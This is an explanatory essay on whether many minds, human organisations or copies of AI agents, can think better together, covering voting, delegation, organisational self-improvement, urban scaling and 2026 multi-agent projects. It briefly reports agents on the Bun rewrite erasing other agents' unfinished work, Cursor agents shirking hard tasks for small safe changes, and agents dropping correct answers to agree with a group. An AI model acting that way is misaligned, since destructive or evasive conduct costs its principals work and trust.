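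If a single call is right with probability $p$, and wrong calls all give the same wrong answer, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right with a lead of $k$ votes is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With one error in a thousand calls and no voting, the models would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves. If they voted on each move until one answer led by three votes, they would complete the million moves about 99.9 percent of the time. In the actual run, they made no mistakes.

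This applies Condorcet's theorem to a very long chain of steps, and it shows that small errors needn't ruin a long chain of delegated work. The method depends on errors being fairly independent, and Meyerson and colleagues helped make them so by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were signs of a confused model. People with a rulebook could solve the same puzzle. The run doesn't show that small steps can add up to a new idea, because the researchers supplied the strategy. They themselves distinguish insight from execution, and they leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

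Other tests let the model decide how to divide the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model and let the model write code to search the text, split it up and ask other models about the pieces. They tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its questions. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of their tasks. One required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, and the other required answering questions about a large collection of code.

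| Set-up | Comparing pairs | Understanding code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the text directly | 0.1 | 24 |
| With code, no delegation | 43.9 | 58 |
| One level of delegation | 58.0 | 62 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 66 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 58 |

GPT-5 could read the whole list in the first task, so delegation did more than make up for a lack of space. Still, over half of the improvement came from letting the model use code. Extra levels of delegation kept helping with the pairs, which are easy to divide, but the third level eliminated the gain on the code questions. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated part of the work with two other models and found that a second level led them to overthink and ask redundant questions, a problem human managers can also have when there are too many layers.

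None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's challenge, because the models had already learned calculus and much else in training. They are like employees who arrive with a university education and forget only what happened at work. A closer test would train a model on no mathematics beyond arithmetic and see whether its copies, each working briefly, could develop calculus together. Success would be strong evidence that understanding can build up across short-lived minds, but failure would be weaker evidence about people, because they can learn permanently from their work.

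### Einstein and the ten thousand physicists

AISafety.info's example of ten thousand average physicists failing to invent general relativity is the best-known argument that some ideas need one exceptional person. It sounds convincing partly because of the word "average". Ten thousand physicists picked at random would include some very good ones, and under the model of selection the best should be nearly four standard deviations above the mean. If all ten thousand are exactly average, the group has no one better to select and has to rely entirely on combining small contributions.

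The history gives some support to both sides. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and he spent most of the next eight years turning this into a theory. He needed mathematics he didn't know, and in 1912 his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, directed him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had founded in the 1850s and others had since developed. In the summer of 1915 Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen. David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, took up the problem, and that November both men arrived at essentially the same equations.

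So Einstein didn't have all the pieces himself, and once he had explained the problem, somebody else could nearly finish it. But Hilbert was a much better mathematician than average, and he started from Einstein's idea that gravity is a matter of geometry, which Einstein had pursued almost alone for years. A committee could have supplied the mathematics much faster than Einstein found it, but its members would first have had to know that they needed it.

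The answer also depends on how long the ten thousand have. Physicists later found another route to Einstein's equations, by treating gravity as a force carried by particles and working out how such particles must behave. They already knew the result they were aiming for, which made it much easier, but their success suggests that physicists might have reached general relativity without Einstein, perhaps some decades later. The argument is therefore much stronger as a claim that the group would be slower than as a claim that it would never succeed.

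Those who believe in collective understanding can also point out that scientists together know far more than any one of them does. An extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Very few people, if any, have understood all of it in detail.

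The same proof also shows that when nobody holds the whole argument, a group can be wrong for years about whether the argument is complete. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but a large part was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published that part in 2004, in more than a thousand pages. However, Gorenstein had laid out a plan for the proof in the early 1970s, so one person could hold the outline even though the details were spread over many people.

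Science also builds on individual insights by making them easier to learn. A good physics student today can learn general relativity in a year, because teachers and textbook writers have spent a century finding clearer ways to explain it. In terms of the relay, this keeps $c$ small compared with $T$, so each generation has time left to add something. Science can then go much further than any one person could alone, even if every new idea has to fit in one person's head.

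Progress by small steps would stop only at an idea that nobody could learn enough to have, however well others had done the preliminary work. We can't judge from history how common such ideas are, because people made every discovery in it.

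## Why organisations have not improved their own thinking without limit

An organisation can try to improve how it thinks by hiring better people, buying better tools or reorganising itself, and could then use that better thinking to find further improvements. People who write about AI use the term *intelligence explosion* for the same process in a machine, where a system that is good at designing AI improves itself and so becomes better at making the next improvement. If organisations are already more intelligent than individuals, they have had a long time to start one.

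### Benthall's argument

Sebastian Benthall's post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, sets out the usual case for worrying about AI. Machines are getting smarter. Once one is far enough above human level, it will try to enhance itself, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, and it will become a superintelligence. Its goals probably won't be friendly to people unless people take precautions, and if they aren't, the result could be disastrous.

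Benthall then applied the argument to organisations instead of machines, counting an organisation's computers as part of it. Economists already model organisations as having preferences, and many organisations are vastly better than any individual at getting what they prefer. They also try to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research. So if intelligences above human level turn themselves into superintelligences, organisations should already be doing it. Benthall thought that they were, and that people should therefore worry now about organisations with bad goals. A new AI seemed less revolutionary to Benthall, since it would have to compete with the superintelligences that already exist.

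Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in a company, so either companies aren't above human level in the way that matters, or being above human level isn't enough to cause one.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought that companies weren't superhuman in the relevant sense. He had told Benthall that a superhuman intelligence must be at least as good as people at almost everything, including proving theorems, composing music and manipulating others. Some companies are better than people at digging oil wells, but none is better at everything. Companies also consist of people, who aren't especially rational and whose brains are limited by the size of their skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

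Benthall answered that only skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so an oil company doesn't need to be able to compose music. Many organisations also have warehouses full of computers, so their computing power isn't limited by the size of human skulls.

The answer about goals would also count narrow systems as generally intelligent. As a commenter pointed out, the chess computer Deep Blue's only goal was to win at chess, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. People are versatile because they can learn things they never needed before. Benthall replied that a company that suddenly needed a good flute player would hire one. That is a fair reply, and it means a rich company is about as versatile as the people it can recruit. But hiring is a form of selection, so the company's flute player can be no better than the best one it can find.

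The answer about warehouses is stronger, and gets stronger as computers do more of the thinking. But if a company's computers came to do thinking that no person could, the company would be superintelligent because its AI was. Another reader of the post couldn't think of any way for an organisation to improve itself recursively without AI.

### What an organisation can't change

An organisation can replace its people, train them and change who reports to whom, but it can't alter the basic processes by which they think. Arbital gives this as a reason why companies improve so little, since almost all of a company's intelligence is its people's. For example, a programmer who tries to remember a security check every time will sometimes forget it, whereas a program with the check built in will always run it. Skills are also slow to copy, since training two people to understand a large program takes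 about twice as long as training one. AI Impacts adds that nobody can easily separate a person's mental abilities from one another, which limits how an organisation can rearrange them.

An organisation can still improve everything around its members' minds. Benthall's example was a software company whose developers improve their own issue tracker, the program they use to track bugs and planned features. A commenter mentioned Eclipse, a program for writing software, which its developers use to write Eclipse itself. Each improvement to Eclipse makes the next one a little easier.

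How far such a loop goes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first is worth one unit and each leads to another $k$ times as large. If $k$ is below 1, the total approaches

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.9$, it never exceeds 10. With $k = 1.1$, it passes 1,000 in the 49th round and keeps accelerating. One of Benthall's critics said that $k$ is much less than 1 for companies. Nobody has measured $k$, but it seems likely to be that low for Eclipse, because a better version saves its developers some typing and searching, but they still have to work out what to build next.

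### People with aims of their own

Organisations also face what economists call the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests may differ from the principal's and whose work the principal can't fully check.

For example, suppose that new forecasting software would save a company $5 million a year, but its head of forecasting would lose half her staff and a $50,000 bonus. If the owner knew that the software worked, he would pay her $50,000 to adopt it. But she is the person he would ask, and she can tell him, perhaps sincerely, that it isn't ready. If he instead offers her a share of the savings, she may cut costs that show up in the accounts and let others rise unnoticed.

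Attempts to improve an organisation's thinking are especially likely to run into this problem because they tend to change who has influence. For example, Arbital suggests that managers avoid prediction markets because the forecasts embarrass them. It also mentions executives who pass up company profits because they fear being personally liable in court.

Organisations often respond to problems with rules and approvals, and according to Arbital, a company's attempts to improve itself tend to bog it down in bureaucracy. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which is about how fast AI could improve itself, Yudkowsky brought up the shutdown menu of Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in the menu and debated it for over a year, and they produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

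Bureaucracy can be useful, though. The staff of a McDonald's probably couldn't work out from scratch how to run a restaurant, but they can reliably make a decent hamburger by following head office's procedures. Such procedures do more to prevent bad work than to produce brilliant work, so an organisation can improve in this way for decades without getting any better at having new ideas.

### Larger companies

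If these problems get worse as organisations grow, large organisations should get less out of each person. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, using data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies. West blamed bureaucracy, saying that if a company's initial idea succeeds, it hires more and more people to do administrative work.

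A commenter cited this work against Benthall, and another replied that companies "rule the world anyway". The reply has some merit, because profit per employee is a poor measure of how well a company thinks. A company that makes $50,000 from each of 100 employees earns $5 million. If it grows to 1,000 employees and makes only $20,000 from each, it earns $20 million, so its owners are better off.

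Later research co-written by West makes the picture less clear. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) studied 31,553 companies on US markets and 3,160 on Chinese ones. It measured a company's size by its assets $A$, and fitted each of the other quantities $X$ to a power law, $X = cA^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the quantity grows proportionally less than assets.

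| Quantity | β, US | β, China |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Net income (profit) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Employees | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Research and development | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Among the US companies, doubling the assets goes with about 10 percent less profit per dollar of assets. But the number of employees grows even more slowly than profit, so profit per employee rises by about 8 percent. This needn't contradict the earlier finding, because companies with a lot of equipment and few workers can make a large profit per employee, and they are big by assets but small by headcount. Still, the case that people become less productive in larger companies depends on how one measures size. The figures for research are stronger evidence. Each doubling of assets goes with about 13 percent less research spending per dollar of sales.

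Zhang and colleagues also worked out how companies should grow over time. If debt stays in proportion to assets, then assets grow in proportion to profit:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{0.85}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A \propto t^{1/(1-0.85)} \approx t^{6.7}.$$

A correction for small companies lowers the exponent to about 5.8, which fits the US data well. A company on this curve grows by about 12 percent in its fiftieth year and 6 percent in its hundredth. The percentage would stay constant under exponential growth and rise in an explosion.

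Stock markets as a whole do grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because new companies keep replacing old ones. If so, the economy grows steadily partly because new organisations replace those that have stopped improving, which is different from an organisation improving itself.

### Larger cities

Cities appear to gain from size. In Scientific American's *Bigger Cities Do More with Less*, Bettencourt and West reported that when a city's population doubles, measures such as wages and patents per person rise by around 15 percent. They fitted a power law here too, $Y = cP^{\beta}$, where $P$ is the population and $Y$ is the whole city's total for a measure. Most of the exponents below are from *Urban Scaling Reconsidered*, a review of this research. The patent exponent is from *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016), and the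 wage exponent is from *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026).

| Quantity | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, China | 1.15 | +11% |
| GDP, European Union | 1.26 | +20% |
| GDP, Germany | 1.13 | +9% |
| Wages, US | 1.13 | +9% |
| Patents, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crime, US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Road area, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |

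An exponent of 1.15 means that output per person rises by about 11 percent each time a city's population doubles, since $2^{0.15}$ is about 1.11, and not by 15 percent, as people often assume. Even at face value, the effect is modest. A city of ten million would produce about twice as much per person as a city of 100,000, despite having a hundred times as many people. Serious crime rises with city size about as steeply as GDP does, which suggests that the exponents partly measure how often people meet, and not only how well they think.

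The exponents are also less reliable than they look. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that they depend on the statistical method and on where one draws a city's boundary. *Urban Scaling Reconsidered* describes a study in which the exponent for land area ranged from 0.33 to 1.29 across about 5,000 definitions of French cities. In England and Wales, *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) found that most indicators grow in proportion to population, whatever the boundaries. For patents in the UK, the exponent is 1.13 across all cities but 0.99 across small ones. Using totals also makes the pattern look tighter than it is, because a city with ten times as many people will have roughly ten times the income whether or not size makes anyone more productive. Size explains relatively little of the difference in income per person between US cities.

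Cities may also be large because they are rich. Places with good harbours or good government attract people, and productive workers may prefer big cities. In French data, wages are about 3.5 percent higher in places that are twice as dense, but correcting for these effects reduces the difference to about 1.4 percent.

Marquis and Barthelemy object that comparing different cities on one date doesn't show what happens when a city grows. Comparing 363 US metropolitan areas in 2006 gives the exponent of 1.13 for wages, while following each city from 1969 to 2015 gives an average of between 4 and 5. The higher figure doesn't mean that growth makes cities vastly more productive, because it also includes wage growth with national causes. If a city's population rises by 10 percent while its total wages rise by 50 percent, mostly for reasons that affect the whole country, its exponent is about 4.3.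 In Sweden, wages were 9.4 percent higher in labour markets twice the size, but outside the largest markets, population growth didn't predict wage growth. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues had themselves found, in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), that cities that are rich for their size tend to stay that way.

*Urban Scaling Reconsidered* concludes that the effect is real but smaller than early research suggested, which seems fair. If people do become somewhat more productive in bigger cities, with nobody in charge of the whole, this suggests the trouble with big companies lies in how they are run. *Universities Scale Like Cities* found that universities that publish more papers also get more citations per paper. This fits the idea, because universities mostly let researchers choose their own topics, though some of the extra citations may be due to the universities' fame.

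But the contrast between companies and cities arises partly because the figures measure different things. The figures for cities measure output or wages, while the best-known figure for companies measures profit, which is what remains after paying wages. In Zhang and colleagues' US data, *sales* per employee rise by about 12 percent when assets double, much like GDP per person in cities. Some of that increase must come from having more equipment per worker, so neither comparison shows clearly how size affects thinking.

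### Centuries of improvement

Over longer periods, organisations have become far better at thinking. Writing let them store more than their members could remember, and keep it after those members died. Double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants were using by about 1300, records each transaction in two accounts, so the totals don't match if a clerk gets one entry wrong. This eased the principal-agent problem by helping owners check on distant agents. From 1665, scientific journals let researchers build on the work of people they had never met. Computers then let organisations search and analyse more records than anyone could read in a lifetime.

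These inventions also helped people make later ones, and this loop of self-improvement has had an enormous total effect. The commenter who cited diminishing returns against Benthall agreed that, compared with hunter-gatherers, "we might as well be a Singularity". Diminishing returns don't rule out breakthroughs that change what effort can achieve, or exponential growth if people keep putting in more effort. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is about 19 times as large after a century.

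This is the best evidence on Benthall's side, and it shows that organisations haven't reached a fixed limit. But the improvement took centuries, and very little of it stayed inside one organisation. Any merchant could learn double-entry bookkeeping, and companies today usually get better methods from someone else. The inventions also didn't change the human brain. In 2008 Yudkowsky judged that computers hadn't yet improved people's thinking even as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

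### Engelbart's tools for making tools

An organisation could try to keep its improvements to itself. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help its staff develop better tools. It keeps the best tools secret until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this could work.

The closest real example he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to augment human intellect. Engelbart wanted people to get better at improving things, including their own ways of improving them. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier* explains that his strategy was to develop new tools and new working practices together. In 1968, before a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, his team demonstrated the first mouse the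 public had seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents like those of the later web.

If good tools for making tools could let one group get far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team had an excellent chance. It had a head start of many years on what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, as Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams*. The team's tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that giving the team a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

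Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart couldn't have gained an ever-growing lead over everyone else, and said this was because Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the labour of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the share that goes into the mechanical work of typing by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. As in Amdahl's law, the part of the job that doesn't get faster, here thinking, limits the overall gain.

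The team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a group produces 1 percent of the advances it uses, tools that make it 50 percent more productive speed up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. The gains also shrink with each round. If a 50 percent improvement leads to one of 10 percent and then one of 1 percent, the group ends up about 67 percent more productive, but it still produces far less than a world with a thousand times as many people.

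These figures are only illustrative. Engelbart's project was also a weak test of UberTool's plan, because he wasn't trying to get ahead of the rest of the world and he showed his best ideas to the people who would have been his rivals. The mouse did succeed, but by spreading to everyone. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the thinking that Engelbart's team had to leave to other people.

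## Whether copies of an AI combine better than people do

A company can't copy its best engineer, so it has to find and train somebody else, who arrives with different knowledge and aims. An AI is a program, so its owner can run as many exact copies as the available computers allow. Some of the limits on human organisations may therefore come from the people in them rather than from working as a group.

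### Which limits loosen

Copying an AI saves a lot of training. Genewein and colleagues list *lossless replication*, which copies an AI's memories along with its program, as one of the advantages of digital minds. If a thousand people each need two days to catch up on a project, they spend 2,000 working days catching up. One AI can do the reading, and its owner can then make 999 copies that already know what it read. The saving shrinks once they start work, because each copy learns different things and has to tell the others.

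With copying, a group can also consist entirely of copies of its best member. Suppose that half of the variance in the quality of ideas comes from lasting differences between people, and the other half from luck. If ideas average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, as before, the best idea from a thousand different people averages 165. The most able of these people has ideas that average 146, and the best idea from a thousand copies of that person would average about 192 if the copies' luck is independent. If their luck has a correlation of 0.75, because copies tend to have the same ideas, that average falls to 169, only slightly better than the mixed group.

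People must each learn a lesson separately, whereas identical AIs could pool their learning. Training changes an AI's internal settings, and developers can average the changes from many copies, so a thousand copies could each try something different and all benefit. Genewein and colleagues caution that studying records of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn to make good ones. The settings of today's models also stay fixed after training, so copies at work mostly share what they learn by writing it down.

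AIs can take in information much faster than people. In the earlier example, the head of a company receives a single page that condenses a thousand reports. A language model can read several books in seconds, so it could read all thousand reports. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. AIs needn't even communicate in language, which carries far less information than thought does. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that they could send each other data at any speed. However, Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has helped people by forcing them to form abstractions. An AI has less need to work out what matters if it can pass on everything.

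Adding people to a group doesn't make anyone think faster, but better computers can speed up an AI. If a job would take one person ten years, and one year of that work has to be done in sequence, a thousand people would need about a year. A thousand AIs working ten times as fast would need about five weeks. This speedup applies only to thinking, so physical tests, such as bending an aircraft wing until it breaks, would take just as long.

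According to Arbital, copies of a single AI would cooperate perfectly, which would remove the principal-agent problem. A copy in charge of forecasting would have no bonus to protect and no reason to hide that new software worked. Ngo was less sure that members of an AI group would share goals, especially if their developers trained them individually. He also described a difficulty in training a group together. A member that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt the others, and the resulting drop in the group's reward then trains that member to stop trying.

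Finally, a developer can build one larger mind instead of adding another copy. Ngo thought that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a single brain develop to fit each other. Nobody can test this on people, but it is plausible, especially for discoveries that depend on seeing many facts at once. Ngo thought groups had an advantage too, because they can reorganise themselves much more easily than a brain can.

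One reader of Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. The reader suggested cutting all the cables between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides still pursue goals. If copies exchanged enough data, each side might be unable to pursue goals without the other, and adding a copy would be more like enlarging a single mind than adding a member to a group.

### Blind spots that copies share

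If exact copies of an AI all answer a question the same way, a thousand votes are no more reliable than one. Groups of people have a milder form of this problem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary, and voting can cancel the resulting errors, which is how the million-step Towers of Hanoi run succeeded. But voting can't remove a mistake that every copy learned in training.

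Developers can give copies different instructions or combine models from different companies. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more copies with different instructions can achieve together than separately. They think today's AI agents often specialise only superficially, and that groups of them gain mostly by working in parallel. A developer could produce deeper specialisation by training one copy on many lifetimes of simulated experience in a field and then copying that specialist.

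*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) is more optimistic about groups. It argues that intelligence has always come from the interaction of distinct perspectives, and that this will also be true of AI. Its evidence includes experiments on models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning resembles a conversation among several voices, and this accounts for their greater accuracy on hard problems. This is good evidence that different perspectives help, but a single model supplied all of them, so a group of its copies may have less to add.

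### Experiments with up to a hundred agents

An AI *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and the system then combined their results. In the other three, they talked directly to each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The study covered 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

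Groups with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30 would rise to about 54. Agents that talked directly to each other did 9.2 percent better at finding information on the web. On planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

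Groups also multiplied errors, by the researchers' measure 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents tended to make results worse if a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which arrangement would work best, and was right for 87 percent of the configurations not used to fit it.

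Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total amount of computing, so each member of a group had less to work with than a lone agent. This is like comparing ten people who have six minutes each with one person who has an hour. It is a fair test of whether dividing a fixed amount of thinking improves it. But organisations usually add members to get more thinking done, and the losses on planning don't show what would happen if each new agent came with additional computing.

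In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among two to 100 agents, so that no agent had all the information. The agents had to exchange messages until they all knew the answer. The easiest problems included finding the largest number in a list, where one agent can collect a result from each of the others. Harder ones, such as sorting the list, could require every agent to hear from every other.

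The table shows how often the best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded.

| Problems | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 37% |
| Easiest level | 62% |
| Hardest level | 12% |
| Hardest level, 50 or more agents | 0% |

To check that the problems weren't too hard in themselves, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, two agents' success rate was 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's. If the single agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, a 49 percent drop would leave the pair at about 41 percent. With 50 agents, the drop was 80 to 100 percent on the two harder levels.

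A lack of communication doesn't fully explain these failures. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek's answers scored 88 percent with credit for partly correct work, but 62 percent when only complete success counted. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents often had the information they needed but couldn't put it together. Higher bandwidth alone wouldn't solve that problem.

The test puts groups at a disadvantage in some ways. Every agent had to give the complete answer, whereas a company usually needs only one person to have it. The amount of data also grew with the number of agents, and nobody had a fixed role or a manager. Since a lone agent could read everything, splitting the data made the task harder without any benefit. A group would be more useful if there were more data than one agent could read.

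In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. The copies had different personalities and areas of expertise, and each could read everything said so far. After three rounds, the first copy gave the group's answer. Performance generally rose and then fell as the group grew, but adding copies never helped small models.

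Larger groups produce longer discussions, and length alone might confuse a model, so Li and colleagues added meaningless filler to make every discussion the same length. Two copies of Qwen2.5-72B got 61 percent of abstract algebra questions right, four copies got 73 percent and eight got 65 percent. The researchers attributed the decline to the difficulty of coordinating, but the evidence is thin. Each group answered only 17 questions, three times each, so the drop from four copies to eight was four answers out of 51. Llama-3.1-70B's score on logical reasoning fell by 27 percentage points between one copy and eight, which is harder to attribute to chance.

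Li and colleagues also describe research in which agents worked out the right answer and then abandoned it to agree with the group. Copies that behave like this lose what little independence they started with.

In software, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured coordination overhead in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The researchers had between one and 32 agents build web applications using the Kimi K2 model. On most tasks, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they called the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens kept rising as they added agents, and a customer who wants one application pays for the total. The result shows when extra agents become more expensive, not that eight agents are the best value.

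They also tried a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists who communicated only when necessary. It used about as many tokens as other ways of organising agents and produced work of competitive quality, but took longer.

### What large teams achieved in 2026

Companies have run much larger teams on much harder tasks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents at the software company Cursor wrote a web browser. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) recounts how Claude translated most of Bun, a widely used set of programming tools, into another language. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* covers the largest effort,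 in which OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or develop a singularity in finite time. The agents had already solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

| Project | Agents | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | two weeks | 100,000 lines of code |
| Web browser | hundreds | about a week | over a million lines |
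| Bun | about 64 | 11 days | over a million lines |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | about 88 hours | proof |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, but they show that large groups of agents can do useful work together. Sumner estimated that a human team would have needed about a year to translate Bun, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. The agents translated it for about $165,000.

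Getting agents to work together took some effort. Cursor first gave them equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. When Cursor removed that limit, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The agents had no bonuses to protect, so people's conflicting interests can't be the only reason that groups neglect hard problems.

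Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out without talking to each other. This let hundreds of agents work on one program. Adding another role to check quality and resolve conflicts made things worse, because it created a bottleneck and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

On Bun, Sumner had each agent work on separate files. Within about two minutes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents began running commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes in their shared folder. Fixing such problems took about a day. Before starting on all 1,448 files, Sumner had tested the method on three and asked Claude to criticise the results in separate sessions.

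The compiler project is the clearest example of a task limiting a group. At first the agents had hundreds of failing tests to fix, and each could work on a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux operating system. Carlini calls compiling it "one giant task". All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work, so the group did no better than one agent.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an existing compiler. He had GCC compile most of Linux and the agents' compiler handle a random selection of the files. If the result failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled at least one of those files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Like de Prony, he had found a way to make serial work parallel. But a person had to think of the method, and it required a good compiler that already existed.

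The agents had more trouble writing good code than writing a lot of it. Even at its best, their compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other faults, but new features often broke old ones, and he judged that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared the result to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might produce. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real-world project. More copies of Opus 4.5 might never have made the improvement that came from using a somewhat better model.

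### How much the 10,000 agents contributed

The Navier–Stokes proof is a much better candidate for stacking, because mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for generations. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. If every agent had sent one message to each of the others, there would have been almost 100 million messages. The group therefore worked with far less communication than is assumed in the simplest model of coordination overhead.

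It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the number of agents, because the model, the number of agents and what they knew all changed together. The agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", then OpenAI's best public model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI also switched them to a further-trained version during the effort, and gave them the solution to the Euler problem as a starting point. Switching every agent to a better-trained version mid-project is an advantage of digital minds, since no company could retrain 10,000 employees in the middle of a project.

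The agents may have had outside help in choosing a direction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had used AI tools to produce a related proof and verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of this work and then concentrated on "forcing", a part of the problem that people often ignore. OpenAI says it began after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Two people with AI tools had thus made substantial progress without 10,000 agents. Others can also use even a rumour that a problem is solvable to decide where to direct their effort.

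### Models, organisation or tasks

Whether a group has anything to gain seems to depend on the task. Kim and colleagues tested groups of the same models on two tasks, and found large gains in financial analysis and large losses in planning. Carlini's agents stopped helping each other when they moved from separate tests to Linux, until he divided the work differently.

Organisation then determines how much of the possible gain a group achieves. The clearest example is Cursor's change from equal agents to planners and workers. Lin thought the agents' instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. This is encouraging for AI groups, because a developer can try a new structure in an afternoon and revert it if it fails, while a company that reorganises its staff may need a year to find out whether it helped.

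The effect of better models is less straightforward. Small models gained nothing from discussion in Li and colleagues' experiments, and DeepSeek succeeded 4.5 times as often as the weakest model in SILO-BENCH. Yet Kim and colleagues cite research in which the advantage of groups shrank as models improved. Both can be true, because a better model needs less help with a given task but can also use help on harder tasks, where a weak model would only add mistakes. If so, experiments in which older models answer exam questions are weak evidence of what today's best models can do together on problems that none of them can solve alone.

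The successful projects also had unusually good ways to check the work. The agents writing the compiler could check theirs against tests and GCC, the new version of Bun had to pass a compiler that catches many errors, and Lean could verify the mathematical proofs. Corporate strategy has no such checks, and if one copy of a model misjudged a merger, the other copies would probably make the same mistake.

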